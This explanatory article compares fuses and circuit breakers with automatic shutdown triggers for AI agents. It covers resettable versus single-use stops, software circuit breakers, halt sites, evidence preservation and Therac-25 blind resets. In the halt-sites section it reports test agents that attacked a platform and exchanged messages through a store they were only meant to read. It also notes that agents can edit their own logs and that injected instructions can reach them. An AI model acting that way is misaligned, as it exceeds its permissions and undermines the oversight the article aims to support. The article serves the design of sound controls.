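# Resettable or single-use: how automatic shutdown triggers for AI agents should behave after they fire

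## How do a fuse and a circuit breaker protect a circuit, and how do they differ?

A fuse and a circuit breaker both cut off an electric circuit automatically when too much current flows through it. A fuse melts and someone must replace it before the circuit works again, whereas a breaker separates a pair of contacts and someone can switch it back on with a lever. An AI agent is an AI model joined to a program that lets it act through tools, accounts and services with little supervision. Its operator can set it to halt automatically when a measured condition, such as its hourly spending, crosses a limit. This automatic halt is called a trip, and a false trip (or nuisance trip) is one with no real fault behind it. A reset clears the stop so that the same system can run again. The operator must choose whether a tripped agent can be reset, like a breaker, or is permanently stopped, like a blown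 fuse. That choice should take into account that people under pressure tend to restart a stopped system before they know why it stopped. The comparison with circuits is limited because current closely tracks the danger to a cable, whereas an agent can do harm while every measurement is in its normal range.

A circuit can carry too much current because of an overload or a short circuit. In an overload, the circuit is sound but carries more current than it should, such as when three heaters share one extension lead or a motor has seized. In a short circuit, current flows through a path of almost no resistance between two points that should be at different voltages, such as where a nail has gone through a cable. An overload might run at one and a half times the normal current and take an hour to do damage, while a short circuit can reach thousands of amps and ruin the same cable in about a millisecond.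 A protective device has to interrupt both, but it also has to keep the circuit closed during the harmless surge when a motor starts.

### Inside a fuse

A fuse holds a thin metal element in series with the circuit, so all the circuit's current passes through it. The current heats the element at a rate of I²R, where I is the current and R is the element's resistance, so doubling the current quadruples the heat. In normal service, the element has little resistance and loses heat as fast as it gains it. During an overcurrent, heat builds up until the element melts, as EC&M's *Electrical Calculations Handbook* describes. In a severe fault, the element vaporises.

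When a fuse's element melts, current keeps flowing across the gap through an arc, a column of gas hot enough to conduct. The circuit opens only when the arc goes out. The consulting engineer John Yoon explains in Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Electrical distribution systems* that sand usually surrounds the element inside the cartridge, where it absorbs the energy and quenches the arc.

A fuse can carry more than its rated current for a while because heat takes time to build up. In Yoon's example, a generic 100 A fuse carries well over 100 A for a few minutes before it opens. Engineers plot this behaviour on a time-current curve, with current on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. A fuse appears as a thin band whose width reflects manufacturing tolerance. A single-element fuse can be quick enough for short circuits or slow enough to survive a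 motor's start, but not both. Most fuses in low-voltage power systems therefore have two elements in series, one quick and one slow.

### Inside a circuit breaker

The breaker in a household panel is a miniature circuit breaker, with two sensing parts that share one latch. In the design in Siemens' primer *Miniature Circuit Breakers*, current enters at one terminal, runs through a coil, crosses the contacts, passes through a bimetal strip and leaves at the other terminal.

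The bimetal strip responds to overloads. Its two metals expand at different rates, so it bends as it warms and releases the latch if it bends far enough. The coil responds to short circuits. It is an electromagnet, and a very large current gives it enough pull to release the latch at once. Yoon compares the mechanism to a mousetrap. Once either part releases the latch, a spring throws the contacts open. An arc forms here too, and metal guides lead it into a stack of plates called the arc chute, which splits it into several smaller arcs. These go out when the voltage needed to sustain them all exceeds what the supply can provide. The whole process takes a few milliseconds. Older breakers had to wait for the alternating current to pass through zero, which happens twice per cycle, but modern ones force the current down earlier.

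Manufacturers cannot put the trip points wherever they like. IEC 60898-1, the international standard for household breakers, fixes a series of test currents, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Electrical Accessories* (2008) reproduces its 2002 text in full. For a type B breaker with a rated current of 16 A, the requirements work out like this:

| Multiple of rated current | Current | What the breaker must do |
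|---|---|---|
| 1.13 | 18.1 A | Stay closed for an hour |
| 1.45 | 23.2 A | Trip within an hour |
| 2.55 | 40.8 A | Trip in 1 to 60 seconds |
| 3 | 48 A | Take at least 0.1 seconds to trip |
| 5 | 80 A | Trip in less than 0.1 seconds |

The first three rows test the bimetal strip and the last two test the electromagnet. For breakers rated above 63 A, the one-hour period becomes two hours. Between 18.1 and 23.2 A, the breaker passes whether or not it trips. That gap allows for manufacturing variation and temperature, since the figures hold at 30 °C and the strip bends sooner in a warm cupboard. The limits have stayed in place, and when IEC (2015) revised the standard, the main changes concerned terminals, a hot-wire fire test and the diagrams for short-circuit tests. Schneider Electric's *Characteristics of the inverse time-delay over-current opening releases at the reference temperature*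 lists the same 1.13 and 1.45, along with a tighter pair, 1.05 and 1.3, from the industrial standard IEC 60947-2.

The letter B indicates how much current makes the breaker's electromagnet fire. Type B fires somewhere between 3 and 5 times the rated current, type C between 5 and 10, and type D between 10 and 20. The three types exist to prevent false trips. *Fuses Versus Circuit Breakers for Low Voltage Applications*, a paper by Hansen, Jordan and colleagues for the fuse maker Mersen, puts the starting current of an industrial motor at up to eight times its full-load current, for half a second to two seconds. At that level, a motor that normally draws 10 A would briefly draw 80 A. The electromagnet in a 10 A type B breaker would fire on every start, one in a type C breaker might or might not, and one in a type D breaker would not.

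Because of this extra tolerance, a real fault of 80 A would not move the type D electromagnet either, so the slower bimetal strip would have to trip the breaker. Weinmann writes in *What you need to know about miniature circuit breaker trip curves*, written for the breaker maker ABB, that a fast curve protects well but causes frequent and costly false trips, while a higher threshold keeps the process running but lets cables get hotter. He adds that finding the right breaker may take some trial and error.

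### Let-through energy

The heat a device lets into the circuit before the current stops matters more than how fast the device acts. Engineers measure this heat as let-through energy, written I²t, which is the square of the current added up over the time it flows. Its unit is the ampere-squared second (A²s), and one A²s delivers one joule of heat to each ohm of resistance in the current's path.

A cable has a limit in the same unit, and the limit comes from a short piece of physics. Over a few seconds almost no heat escapes from the copper, so all of it goes into raising the temperature. A thicker wire has less resistance, in proportion to its cross-section S, and so produces less heat from a given current. It also has more copper to warm, again in proportion to S. The two effects multiply, length cancels out, and the limit grows with the square of the cross-section:

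I²t = k²S²

The factor k combines the electrical and thermal properties of the metal with the temperature rise the insulation can withstand. Electrical Installation Guide's *Verification of the withstand capabilities of cables under short-circuit conditions* gives k as 115 for copper with PVC insulation, which starts at 70 °C under full load and must not exceed 160 °C. A common household cable has a cross-section of 2.5 mm², so it withstands (115 × 2.5)², or 82,656 A²s. The same figure appears in a cable table from the electrical supplier IPD (2022). The estimate is conservative because some heat escapes into the insulation.

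A short circuit of 10,000 A is a severe fault, near the top of what most household breakers can interrupt. If nothing limited the current for 10 milliseconds, half a cycle of a 50 Hz supply, it would deliver 10,000² × 0.01, or 1,000,000 A²s, which is twelve times what that cable can withstand. The copper would reach its limit after 0.83 milliseconds.

A modern breaker keeps the total far lower. According to Hager's *B curve circuit breaker energy let-through values*, a table for the company's own type B range, a 13 A breaker facing a 10,000 A fault lets through 29,000 A²s, about a third of the cable's limit. The 10 A model lets through 24,000 and the 6 A model 20,000. Even at 25,000 A the 13 A breaker passes only 60,000. It manages this because the arc chute starts to oppose the current while the current is still climbing, so the full 10,000 A never flows. (Engineers call that never-reached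 figure the prospective current.)

The formula for the cable's limit holds only for five seconds or less, so it doesn't apply to one entry in Hager's table, for a mild overload of 18.85 A. At that current, the same breaker lets through 213,200 A²s, well over twice the limit. Dividing by the square of the current gives a time of ten minutes, during which most of the heat escapes into the wall.

Current-limiting fuses also limit the fault current, and generally do it better than breakers. Above a certain fault current, the element melts before the first peak of the wave. In *Fuses Outshine Circuit Breakers in Cost, Reliability*, the fuse maker Littelfuse claims that moulded-case breakers, the larger type common in industry, let through up to ten times more energy than fuses do. Hansen and colleagues say that even the fastest breakers let through ten to a hundred times as much as high-speed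 fuses, the kind that protects power electronics. Compared with Hager's 29,000 A²s, a tenfold reduction would be about 3,000 A²s and a hundredfold reduction about 300 A²s.

Both companies sell fuses, but the American standards partly support their claim. Hansen and colleagues point out that the fuse standard, UL 248, caps the peak current and the energy for each class of current-limiting fuse, while the breaker standard, UL 489, sets no such numerical cap. The fuse's advantage is therefore real, but it makes no difference to the copper cable in the example, which survives at both 300 and 29,000. A transistor in a motor drive may not survive the higher figure.

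Fuses also limit current only when the fault is large. Yoon puts the threshold at 30 to 65 times the fuse's rating, or 3,000 to 6,500 A for a 100 A fuse. Below that threshold, a fuse still opens but does not limit the peak current, and a fault that arcs through air may well stay below it. Hansen and colleagues, who favor fuses, concede that a breaker with a low magnetic setting may do better when the devices are large (over 600 A) and the fault current is low.

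### Speed, capacity and age

Much of the published comparison between fuses and breakers comes from companies that sell one or the other, so the claims are worth checking. Littelfuse lists a quicker reaction to overloads among the advantages of fuses, but in Yoon's comparison of generic time-current curves, the breaker opens considerably sooner in the overload region. The fuse has the advantage at high fault currents, where its curve is a narrow band. An American moulded-case breaker takes between half a cycle and a full cycle (8 to 17 milliseconds at 60 Hz) to open at those currents and may trip anywhere within a broad zone. Yoon, who sells neither device, tells readers of Consulting-Specifying Engineer that the choice depends on the application.

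Fuses clearly outperform circuit breakers in breaking capacity, the largest fault current a device can interrupt safely. If the current exceeds that limit, the device may fail to extinguish its own arc and explode. The main American classes of current-limiting fuse interrupt at least 200,000 A. Standard values for household breakers run from 1,500 to 10,000 A, and 20,000 A is the preferred value above that range. Some breakers are rated for 200,000 A, but they are expensive. The extra capacity doesn't benefit a house whose largest possible fault current is 5,000 A, but it might benefit a factory. Hansen and colleagues note that the available fault current can rise over the years, when the utility changes a transformer or the owner adds a generator, until it exceeds the capacity of a breaker that was adequate when installed.

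The evidence on ageing is less clear. A fuse has no moving parts to wear or stick, and each replacement arrives with a fresh factory calibration. A breaker has springs, pivots and a latch that may sit untouched for twenty years and then have to move in milliseconds. Hansen and colleagues cite a 2008 survey of more than 340,000 protective devices by NETA, an American association of electrical testing firms. About 23% of the installed breakers that the firms tested no longer performed to their original specification. As quoted, that figure does not separate breakers that would have tripped late or never from those that would have tripped early or failed on some lesser point. Both sources also have a commercial interest, since the NETA firms sell testing and Hansen and colleagues sell fuses.

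Siemens advertises its miniature breakers as needing no maintenance. The household standard, which covers breakers for "uninstructed people", likewise assumes that nobody will maintain them. To pass, a breaker must withstand 4,000 cycles of closing and opening at its rated current. Hansen and colleagues recommend regular electrical tests for industrial breakers, and American workplace standards require maintenance. Fuses can age too. When one or two of the three fuses on a three-phase supply blow, Hansen and colleagues advise replacing all three, because any remaining fuse may have come close to melting and could open early next time.

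In a three-phase supply, each fuse works independently, so one can blow while the other two stay in service. This partial shutdown can itself cause damage, because a motor that loses one phase may keep drawing power from the other two and overheat. A multi-pole breaker instead has mechanically linked contacts, so an overload on one phase opens all of them.

A protective device can also cut off too much. A large building has protective devices in series, a main one and many smaller ones downstream, and the one nearest the fault should open first so that the rest of the building keeps its power. Engineers call this selective coordination. Fuse makers reduce it to simple ratios of upstream to downstream ratings, often 2 to 1. Coordinating breakers takes more work, because a heavy fault can release the upstream breaker's latch before the downstream breaker has cleared the fault, so both open.

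### What the device shows afterwards

When a breaker trips, its lever moves away from "on". Any further indication depends on the accessories. In the Siemens range, a plain auxiliary switch shows whether the contacts are open, but not whether a fault or a person opened them. A separate fault-signal contact indicates only automatic trips. With both, a control room can tell whether the breaker is on, off, or off because of a trip. Some electronic breakers also record the size of the current that tripped them. Without such a record, resetting an ordinary breaker removes most of the evidence of the trip.

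A blown fuse is a physical record of the event that blew it. Hansen and colleagues describe how a trained electrician can cut one open and often tell an overload from a short circuit, and how a fuse engineer can estimate the current from an X-ray. This evidence remains available after the replacement is in service, as long as the old fuse is kept.

### Holding the lever down

A household circuit breaker will trip even if someone resets it during a short circuit and holds the lever on. The text from the Bureau of Indian Standards requires every household breaker to have a trip-free mechanism, meaning that the contacts return to the open position and remain there "even if the closing command is maintained". The lever moves the contacts through a latch, so once the latch releases, the lever can't hold them closed. The standard permits the contacts to touch for an instant, because they have to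 carry the current before they can interrupt it. According to Siemens, the mechanism works even with the lever locked or sealed in the "on" position. The lever can then point to "on" while the contacts are open, so some models have a second indicator that shows the position of the contacts.

Trip-free design prevents the operator from overriding a trip while it is happening, but the operator can still switch the breaker back on afterwards. Each attempt on a live fault sends another pulse of heat down the cable. With Hager's 13 A breaker and a 10,000 A fault, each pulse is 29,000 A²s. Three pulses too close together for the copper to cool would total 87,000 A²s, which is more than the 2.5 mm² cable can take, even though the breaker would have worked correctly each time.

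### Reusable within limits

The familiar summary, that a breaker is reusable and a fuse is not, needs two corrections.

A breaker that has cleared a large fault may be damaged. The American electrical code defines a breaker as a device that opens "without damage to itself when properly applied within its rating". The household standard is more exact and gives each breaker two capacities, one of which, the rated short-circuit capacity, is printed on the front. To qualify for that rating, a breaker must interrupt the rated current, then, after at least three minutes, close onto the same short circuit and interrupt it again. The laboratory then looks for damage, tests the insulation and checks that the breaker still trips, but does not check that it can carry a normal load.

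That check belongs to the second figure, the service short-circuit capacity, for which the breaker must interrupt the fault three times and then carry about 96% of its rated current for an hour without tripping. For ratings up to 6,000 A the two capacities are equal, but a 10,000 A breaker has a service capacity of 7,500 A, and a 20,000 A breaker one of 10,000 A. A 10,000 A breaker that has just cleared a 9,000 A fault has therefore performed as rated, but no test has established that it can be used again. Hansen and colleagues cite an American workplace standard that requires someone to inspect and test a breaker after a fault close to its limit, before it returns to service.

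The test sequence includes closing the breaker onto a short circuit that nobody has repaired. This is a blind reset, one made without finding out why the breaker tripped. The committee that wrote the standard evidently expected householders to do this, and it required the breaker to survive it at least once.

Replacing a blown fuse does not fix the fault that blew it, and if the fault is still there, the new fuse will melt as quickly as the first. But somebody has to find a spare, and may look at the circuit in the process. Littelfuse uses this as a selling point for fuses, arguing that people ought to check a breaker after it trips but tend to skip the check and "simply reset the breaker". The claim is plausible, but the company offers no figures for it. Its claim that unqualified people cannot tamper with fuses is weaker, since anyone can put in a higher-rated fuse or bridge the holder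 with a piece of metal. American workplace rules forbid anyone to restore power after either device has operated until somebody has determined that it is safe.

### Three ways to come back

Household appliances use a finer classification than "fuse or breaker". Many contain a thermal cut-out, a device that switches off the heat when something has gone wrong and the temperature climbs too high. It differs from a thermostat, which switches on and off all day as part of normal operation. CENELEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2019), a European standard, sorts these protective devices by what has to happen before the appliance can heat again:

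| Class | What restores the current | Operations the device should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Self-resetting cut-out | Cooling down | 300 to 10,000 |
| Manually reset cut-out | A deliberate human act | At least 30 |
| Single-operation device | Complete replacement | One |

The same three classes apply to other automatic stops. A self-resetting stop clears itself after a delay or when readings return to normal. A manual-reset stop stays in place until a person deliberately clears it, which permits a restart but does not cause one. A single-use stop cannot be reversed and must be replaced before operation can resume. The household breaker is a manual-reset device, although moving its lever both clears the stop and restores the current. The classes are stable. IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2026), the new international edition published in May, still covers single-operation devices, and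 IEC gives each of the three classes its own diagram.

In the European text, a manually reset cut-out serves to limit the temperature in a fault, while a self-resetting one serves to "regulate" it, a difference the table doesn't show. If a room heater's thermostat sticks on, a heater with a self-resetting cut-out keeps overheating, shutting off, cooling, and coming back on, at a temperature its designer never intended for daily use. The cut-out now controls the temperature in place of the thermostat, and because the room stays warm, the owner may not know that anything is broken. With a manually reset cut-out, the heater stays off until somebody comes to investigate.

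The classes are broader than their names suggest. In the manually reset class, the "manual operation" can be as simple as pulling out the plug. A voltage-maintained cut-out, for example, stays open while the appliance has power and can reset only after somebody disconnects the appliance. The European definition also puts devices that need a replacement part in the same class as those with a reset button. Appliance makers call the purely single-use kind a thermal link, which the CSN Terminology database's *ČSN EN IEC 60335-1 ed. 4* (2024) defines as a cut-out that operates only once and then requires partial or complete replacement. A bimetallic device counts as "single-operation" if it does not reset above a temperature that its maker declares, even if it resets in severe enough cold.

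## What would count as a fuse or a breaker in a deployed AI agent?

Stopping a program, unlike blowing a fuse, uses nothing up. Its files stay on the disk, and an operator can start it again within seconds, on the same server or another. An AI agent therefore has a fuse only if someone designs the shutdown to destroy or withdraw something.

Product names are a poor guide to whether a stop destroys anything, so it is more useful to ask what can't be recovered after the stop fires. For example, Cohorte AI's *Kill Switches*, the documentation for a small agent-monitoring tool, pairs every "kill" command with a "revive" command.

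### What a stop can destroy

A stop can destroy one part of an agent and leave the rest intact. The smallest part is the instance, a running copy with its own memory, credentials and tasks. Deleting an instance permanently erases its conversation, notes and half-finished work unless there is a backup, but the operator can still launch another.

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let the agent's program use accounts and services. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, explains that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, which the program holding the email account must then carry out. Revoking the program's access therefore blocks the email whatever the model produces. A revoked key normally stays invalid, much like a blown fuse, but the account's administrator can issue a new one in about a minute.

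An agent's configuration is its standing instructions, tools, permissions and limits. Its deployment is the combination of program, configuration and servers that makes it available to users. Companies usually store both as files and keep older versions, so a deletion is easy to undo.

An agent runs on its model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Most companies that run agents rent the model from a developer and cannot delete its weights. The developer could, but would have to find every copy, and nobody can recall weights that have been published for download.

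| Means of stopping | What it ends | Who could still reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking a credential | Access through that key | The account's administrator, with a new key |
| Deleting an instance's memory | Its record of the task | Anyone with a backup |
| Destroying an encryption key | The use of all data locked with it | Anyone with a copy of the key |
| Blowing a one-time element in a chip | Some function of that chip | Nobody, but the agent can run on another chip |
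| Letting a permission lapse | Authority to keep running | Whoever grants renewals |
| Deleting model weights | One copy of the model | Anyone with another copy |

Destroying an encryption key is the most thorough way to delete an agent's memory. If the operator has encrypted the memory and all its backups with one key, erasing the key makes every copy unreadable, including copies the operator has lost track of. Cloud companies commonly impose a waiting period before they erase a customer's key so that the customer can cancel a mistaken request, and the stop is reversible until that period ends.

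The one-time element is the only literal fuse in the table. Many chips contain tiny links that an electric current can permanently alter, and manufacturers use them to lock settings or shut off test functions. A stop that blew such a link would disable hardware but leave the agent's files untouched, so the operator could copy them to another machine.

With a lapsing permission, the agent stops unless somebody keeps renewing its authority. In Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggests building this into data-centre chips, which would stop working unless they received an authorising message every minute. This stop is resettable because the next message could restart the chip.

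None of these methods destroys the whole agent, and how permanent each one is depends on who is trying to reverse it. If a stop revokes the agent's credentials, an operator who cannot issue new ones cannot restart it, but an administrator with the right access can do so within hours. Engineers use the term "lockout" for a state in which the ordinary operator can no longer reset the device. For software, a lockout is usually a more realistic aim than true irreversibility.

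### Stops that somebody can clear

The simplest resettable stop is a pause flag, a stored value that the agent's program reads before each step. While the flag is set, the program waits. When somebody clears it, the agent continues from the same point with its memory and credentials intact. The trade publication TechTarget describes a version called session quarantine, which suspends one problematic thread of work or queue of transactions without crashing the agent. TechTarget contrasts this with a hard stop, which ends the agent's running processes and network connections and revokes its keys.

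A flag held only in a program's working memory is lost when the program restarts. Cohorte AI warns in its documentation that "the agent you just killed comes back alive" in this case, even if the operator restarted the server for an unrelated reason. Saving the flag to disk and loading it at start-up prevents this. An agent stopped for spending more than $5 a minute, the tool's suggested threshold, then stays stopped until somebody explicitly revives it. In the appliance standard's terms, saving the flag turns a self-resetting stop into a manual-reset one.

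According to Cohorte AI, the tool enforces a kill by no longer recording the agent's events. The recording call returns the same empty value whether or not a kill is in effect, so a program that never checks the kill flag separately could presumably keep acting unmonitored.

*Algorithmic Circuit Breakers* (Ugbomeh, 2026) describes a gate outside the model that every tool call must pass through, so the agent cannot avoid the check. The gate can allow the call, pause the run or halt it. A paused run needs something like human approval to continue, while a halt ends the run. The sample code halts a run after 120 seconds, 25 tool calls or 50,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), or as soon as it finds what looks like a secret key in the data. Even a halt is permanent only for that run, because each new run starts its counters at zero.

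### The software circuit breaker

Programmers already use the term "circuit breaker" for something else. When one program depends on another across a network, the second may slow down or fail, and calls to it then pile up until the first program runs out of resources too. The software engineer Michael Nygard popularised a remedy in the book *Release It*, and Martin Fowler set out the code for it in *Circuit Breaker* (2014). A small piece of software sits between the two programs and counts failed calls. It has three states:

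- **Closed:** calls go through as usual.
- **Open:** every call gets an immediate error and never reaches the other program.
- **Half-open:** a few trial calls go through to test whether the fault has cleared.

Suppose an agent books deliveries through a courier company's server, and its calls pass through a breaker with the default settings of *CircuitBreaker* in resilience4j, a Java library. While closed, the breaker stores the outcomes of the last 100 calls. It calculates no failure rate until it has all 100, so it would stay closed even if the first 99 calls failed. At 14:00 the failure rate reaches 50%, and the breaker opens. For the next 60 seconds, every booking fails immediately without reaching the courier's server, which reduces the load on it. The first booking after 14:01 puts the breaker into the half-open state, which lets ten calls through. If five or more fail, the breaker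 opens for another minute. Otherwise, it closes and normal traffic resumes without anyone resetting it.

A household breaker never resets itself. Fowler considers outside intervention reasonable for the breakers in a building, but notes that a software breaker can test the connection itself. In the appliance classification, the software breaker is a self-resetting cut-out, like the one in the overheating room heater. Its settings favour a fast return to service. For Microsoft's .NET programming tools, the company's *Circuit Breaker Policy Fine-tuning Best Practice* (2025) gives defaults that open the breaker when 10% of at least 100 calls fail within 30 seconds, and keep it open for only five seconds. The article recommends short breaks so that the breaker does not block healthy requests after the other service has recovered.

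Manual control is optional. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* recommends a manual reset where recovery times vary widely, and AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* advises letting administrators force the circuit open or closed. In resilience4j, a breaker forced open stays open until someone changes its state, which is the closest the pattern comes to a household breaker.

Self-resetting suits the problem that Nygard and Fowler had in mind. An overloaded server often recovers without help, and a failed trial call usually does little harm. Neither is generally true of a misbehaving agent. If an agent is issuing refunds that break company policy, the payment service will process each one without error. The breaker will record each as a success, so the failure rate will stay at zero and the breaker will never open. If some other alarm did open it, all ten trial refunds would go through. The breaker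 would then close again, since Microsoft treats successful trials as a sign that the fault is gone, even though these would show only that the payment service is working.

Even if the breaker used a better measurement, such as the share of refunds that break policy, its trial calls could still do harm. Under resilience4j's defaults, a breaker facing a lasting fault lets through ten trial calls about once a minute, or nearly 600 an hour. If a server is down, those calls only return errors, but a faulty refund agent could make nearly 600 payments. Lengthening the wait after each failed trial, as Microsoft suggests, would slow the losses but not stop them.

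Fowler and Microsoft also suggest storing blocked requests and sending them when service returns. This is convenient for a courier booking, but if an agent's breaker tripped because its requests were wrong, resetting it would send the whole backlog of bad requests.

### Six places to stop an agent

In a simple electrical loop, opening the circuit at any point stops the current everywhere in it. An agent is spread across several machines, often owned by different companies, and has no such single loop. Perez lists six halt sites, meaning places where somebody can stop a running agent:

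| Halt site | What a halt there does | What it leaves | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends new output | Instructions already issued | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | Cuts off a tool | Retries, substitute tools, other routes | Company deploying the agent |
| The program's server | Ends the program | The option of starting it elsewhere | Deploying company or cloud operator |
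| The model's servers | Stop answering requests | The program, with its tool calls already sent | Model provider |
| The processors | Withholds computing power | Chips already in use, because export controls cover only their purchase | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Shuts down local equipment | Effects elsewhere, and possibly damaged logs | Utility or data centre |

Halting one site can leave the others running, much as a three-phase motor can keep running after one fuse blows. If the model's provider stops answering requests, the agent's program is still running and may still hold valid credentials. If the deploying company shuts down the program, the model keeps serving its other users. Perez does not present the six sites as a complete list. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face. They had exchanged messages through a shared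 store of software components that they were only supposed to read. Closing that store would have been a seventh way to intervene.

Halting the agent at any of the six sites also does not undo what it has already done elsewhere. Suppose a breaker halts the refund agent after 40 improper refunds, with three more requests on their way to the payment service and an email in a customer's inbox promising money. Stopping the model will probably not stop the three requests. Revoking the payment key may stop them, depending on when the payment service checks it, but will not reverse the 40 refunds or recall the email. Effects can also continue for much longer than the few seconds a motor coasts after its breaker opens, since a task the agent has scheduled for next month will still run unless somebody finds it.

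The person who sees the problem may not control any of the places where the agent could usefully be stopped. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls whoever has technical control at a given level the "intervention owner" and notes that this may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Each level also offers narrow and broad stops, from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a data centre, and broader stops tend to cause more collateral disruption.

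Coordination is easier when one company owns the whole system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects to every job running a model on the company's research infrastructure. It halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. But it covers only OpenAI's research machines, and an agent can make many tool calls in 35 seconds. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, tells Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable, but that stopping a system worldwide would be almost impossible.

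### An identical replacement

Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices, and its stop fires because it has paid one supplier eleven times in an hour. The operator deletes the instance and its memory, revokes its key, and starts an identical agent with a new key on the same inbox. In effect, the operator has replaced a fuse without checking the wiring. The first instance is gone for good, which makes the stop look single-use, but an identical agent is running before anyone has investigated the repeated payments.

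Whether the replacement helps depends on where the fault was. If the first instance misread an early message and kept the mistake in its memory, deleting the memory removes the fault. But the fault may be in the inbox. Ugbomeh warns that documents, tickets and web pages can contain malicious instructions, and the new instance will read the same emails. The fault may also be in the configuration, which perhaps has no rule against paying an invoice twice, or in the model, which the new instance shares. In those cases, the operator discards an instance that was working properly and the fault remains.

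If an agent runs normally after a restart, that is weak evidence that the fault has been fixed. A new fuse soon blows if the short circuit hasn't been repaired, but a model's output varies from run to run, so an agent that was shut down for paying someone twice may handle the same inbox correctly for a week before it does so again.

The replacement's counters also start at zero, whereas a cable stays warm after repeated faults. Under Ugbomeh's sample limits, ten successive instances could make 250 tool calls over 20 minutes without any one of them exceeding 25 calls or two minutes. An operator could prevent this by counting calls across the whole task. The new instance may also have no record of the eleven payments, and so may make a twelfth.

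An operator who destroys an agent and starts an identical one without finding the fault has still done a blind reset. An operator who pauses the agent, adds a rule against duplicate payments and then resumes it has made a repair without destroying anything. One of TechTarget's examples comes closer to replacing the faulty part. When a coding agent calls a sensitive code repository after a malware attack, the stop might block access to the repository, replace the secret keys and mark the agent's saved context as invalid. The agent then returns with different access, keys and context, which are the differences most likely to matter.

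### Keeping the evidence

Unlike a blown fuse, a deleted instance leaves nothing to examine, and its memory may have been the only record of which messages it had read, what it was trying to do and which calls it had made. If the shutdown was triggered by a cost above $5 a minute, that reading shows that the agent was overspending, but not whether the cause was a loop, an attack or an unusually large job.

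Evidence can be lost even when nobody deletes it. Cohorte AI's tool saves the reason for a kill but stores no later events from that agent, so its records will not show whether the agent kept trying. A resilience4j breaker also stops recording measurements when it is forced open. Perez notes that cutting the power may destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators need. An agent with permission to edit its own logs can also change them before the stop fires, so Perez recommends keeping essential records where the agent cannot reach them.

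The order of steps can ease much of the conflict. An operator can first revoke the agent's credentials and cut its network connection, which ends most of its ability to act from that machine. The operator then copies the memory, files, configuration and logs to separate storage, and deletes the running instance last. This takes longer than deleting everything immediately, but the delay matters less once the agent is cut off.

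Some of the conflict remains, because anyone who can load a complete copy of an instance and give it new credentials can restart the agent, along with whatever fault it had. The company can reduce that risk by giving the copy to someone outside the team under pressure to resume work, and by letting investigators run it only in isolation. The copy may also contain customers' personal data or stolen passwords, which is a good reason to destroy it eventually, but only after investigators have examined it.

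A saved instance may still not reproduce the fault, because its behaviour depends on the model as well as its memory. A company that rents the model cannot save the weights, so if the provider has since updated or withdrawn that version, investigators will be testing the old memory with a different model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would address this by requiring the preservation of weights and telemetry (automatically collected operating data) after an ordered stop.

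## What happens when people under pressure can reset a safety stop?

Saving a stopped agent's memory and logs helps only if somebody examines them before the agent runs again. Operators of other machines have often reset them without checking why they had stopped, even when the stop had fired for a good reason. The most detailed accounts concern a radiotherapy machine, a light aircraft and British trains, because investigators later worked out what the operator had seen and done before restarting.

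### The Therac-25's "proceed" key

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). A typical treatment delivered about 200 rads, an older unit of absorbed radiation, but several of the patients received more than 10,000.

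X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode, because a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the beam's energy. A turntable swung the right equipment into place for each mode. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the beam came on, a dangerously concentrated beam reached the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware circuits to guard against this. AECL left some of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

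When the software detected a fault, it stopped the treatment in one of two ways. After a "suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "pause", the operator could resume treatment with the settings already entered by pressing a single key, P for "proceed". The operator could do this up to five times before the machine forced a suspend.

On 26 July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the radiation therapy machine stopped five seconds into a patient's treatment and displayed "H-tilt", "no dose" and "treatment pause". The operator pressed P, expecting the machine to deliver the missing dose, but it stopped again. The operator kept pressing P until the fifth pause, when the machine suspended treatment. A hospital technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. An AECL technician later estimated that the first patient had received between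 13,000 and 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer that November. Had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation damage.

Pressing P was standard procedure. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, quotes testimony from an operator in one of the overdose cases: "It was not out of the ordinary for something to stop the machine." Her instructors had told her the machine had "so many safety mechanisms", and she took this to mean an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Some error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers.

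Number 54 appeared at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator had typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and she corrected it so quickly that the software set up part of the machine for one mode and part for the other. When she turned on the beam, the machine paused and showed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed P. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to fetch help when the second exposure hit him. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The patient died five months later.

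An AECL technician later testified that the message meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The dose had been too high, but the concentrated beam had overwhelmed the radiation detectors, so the display showed a low dose. Pressing P to supply the rest therefore looked sensible.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the fault and suggested an electrical problem might be the cause, but an independent firm found none. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the machine gave another patient a fatal overdose and displayed the same message. The intercom worked this time, and the operator heard the patient moaning and rushed in.

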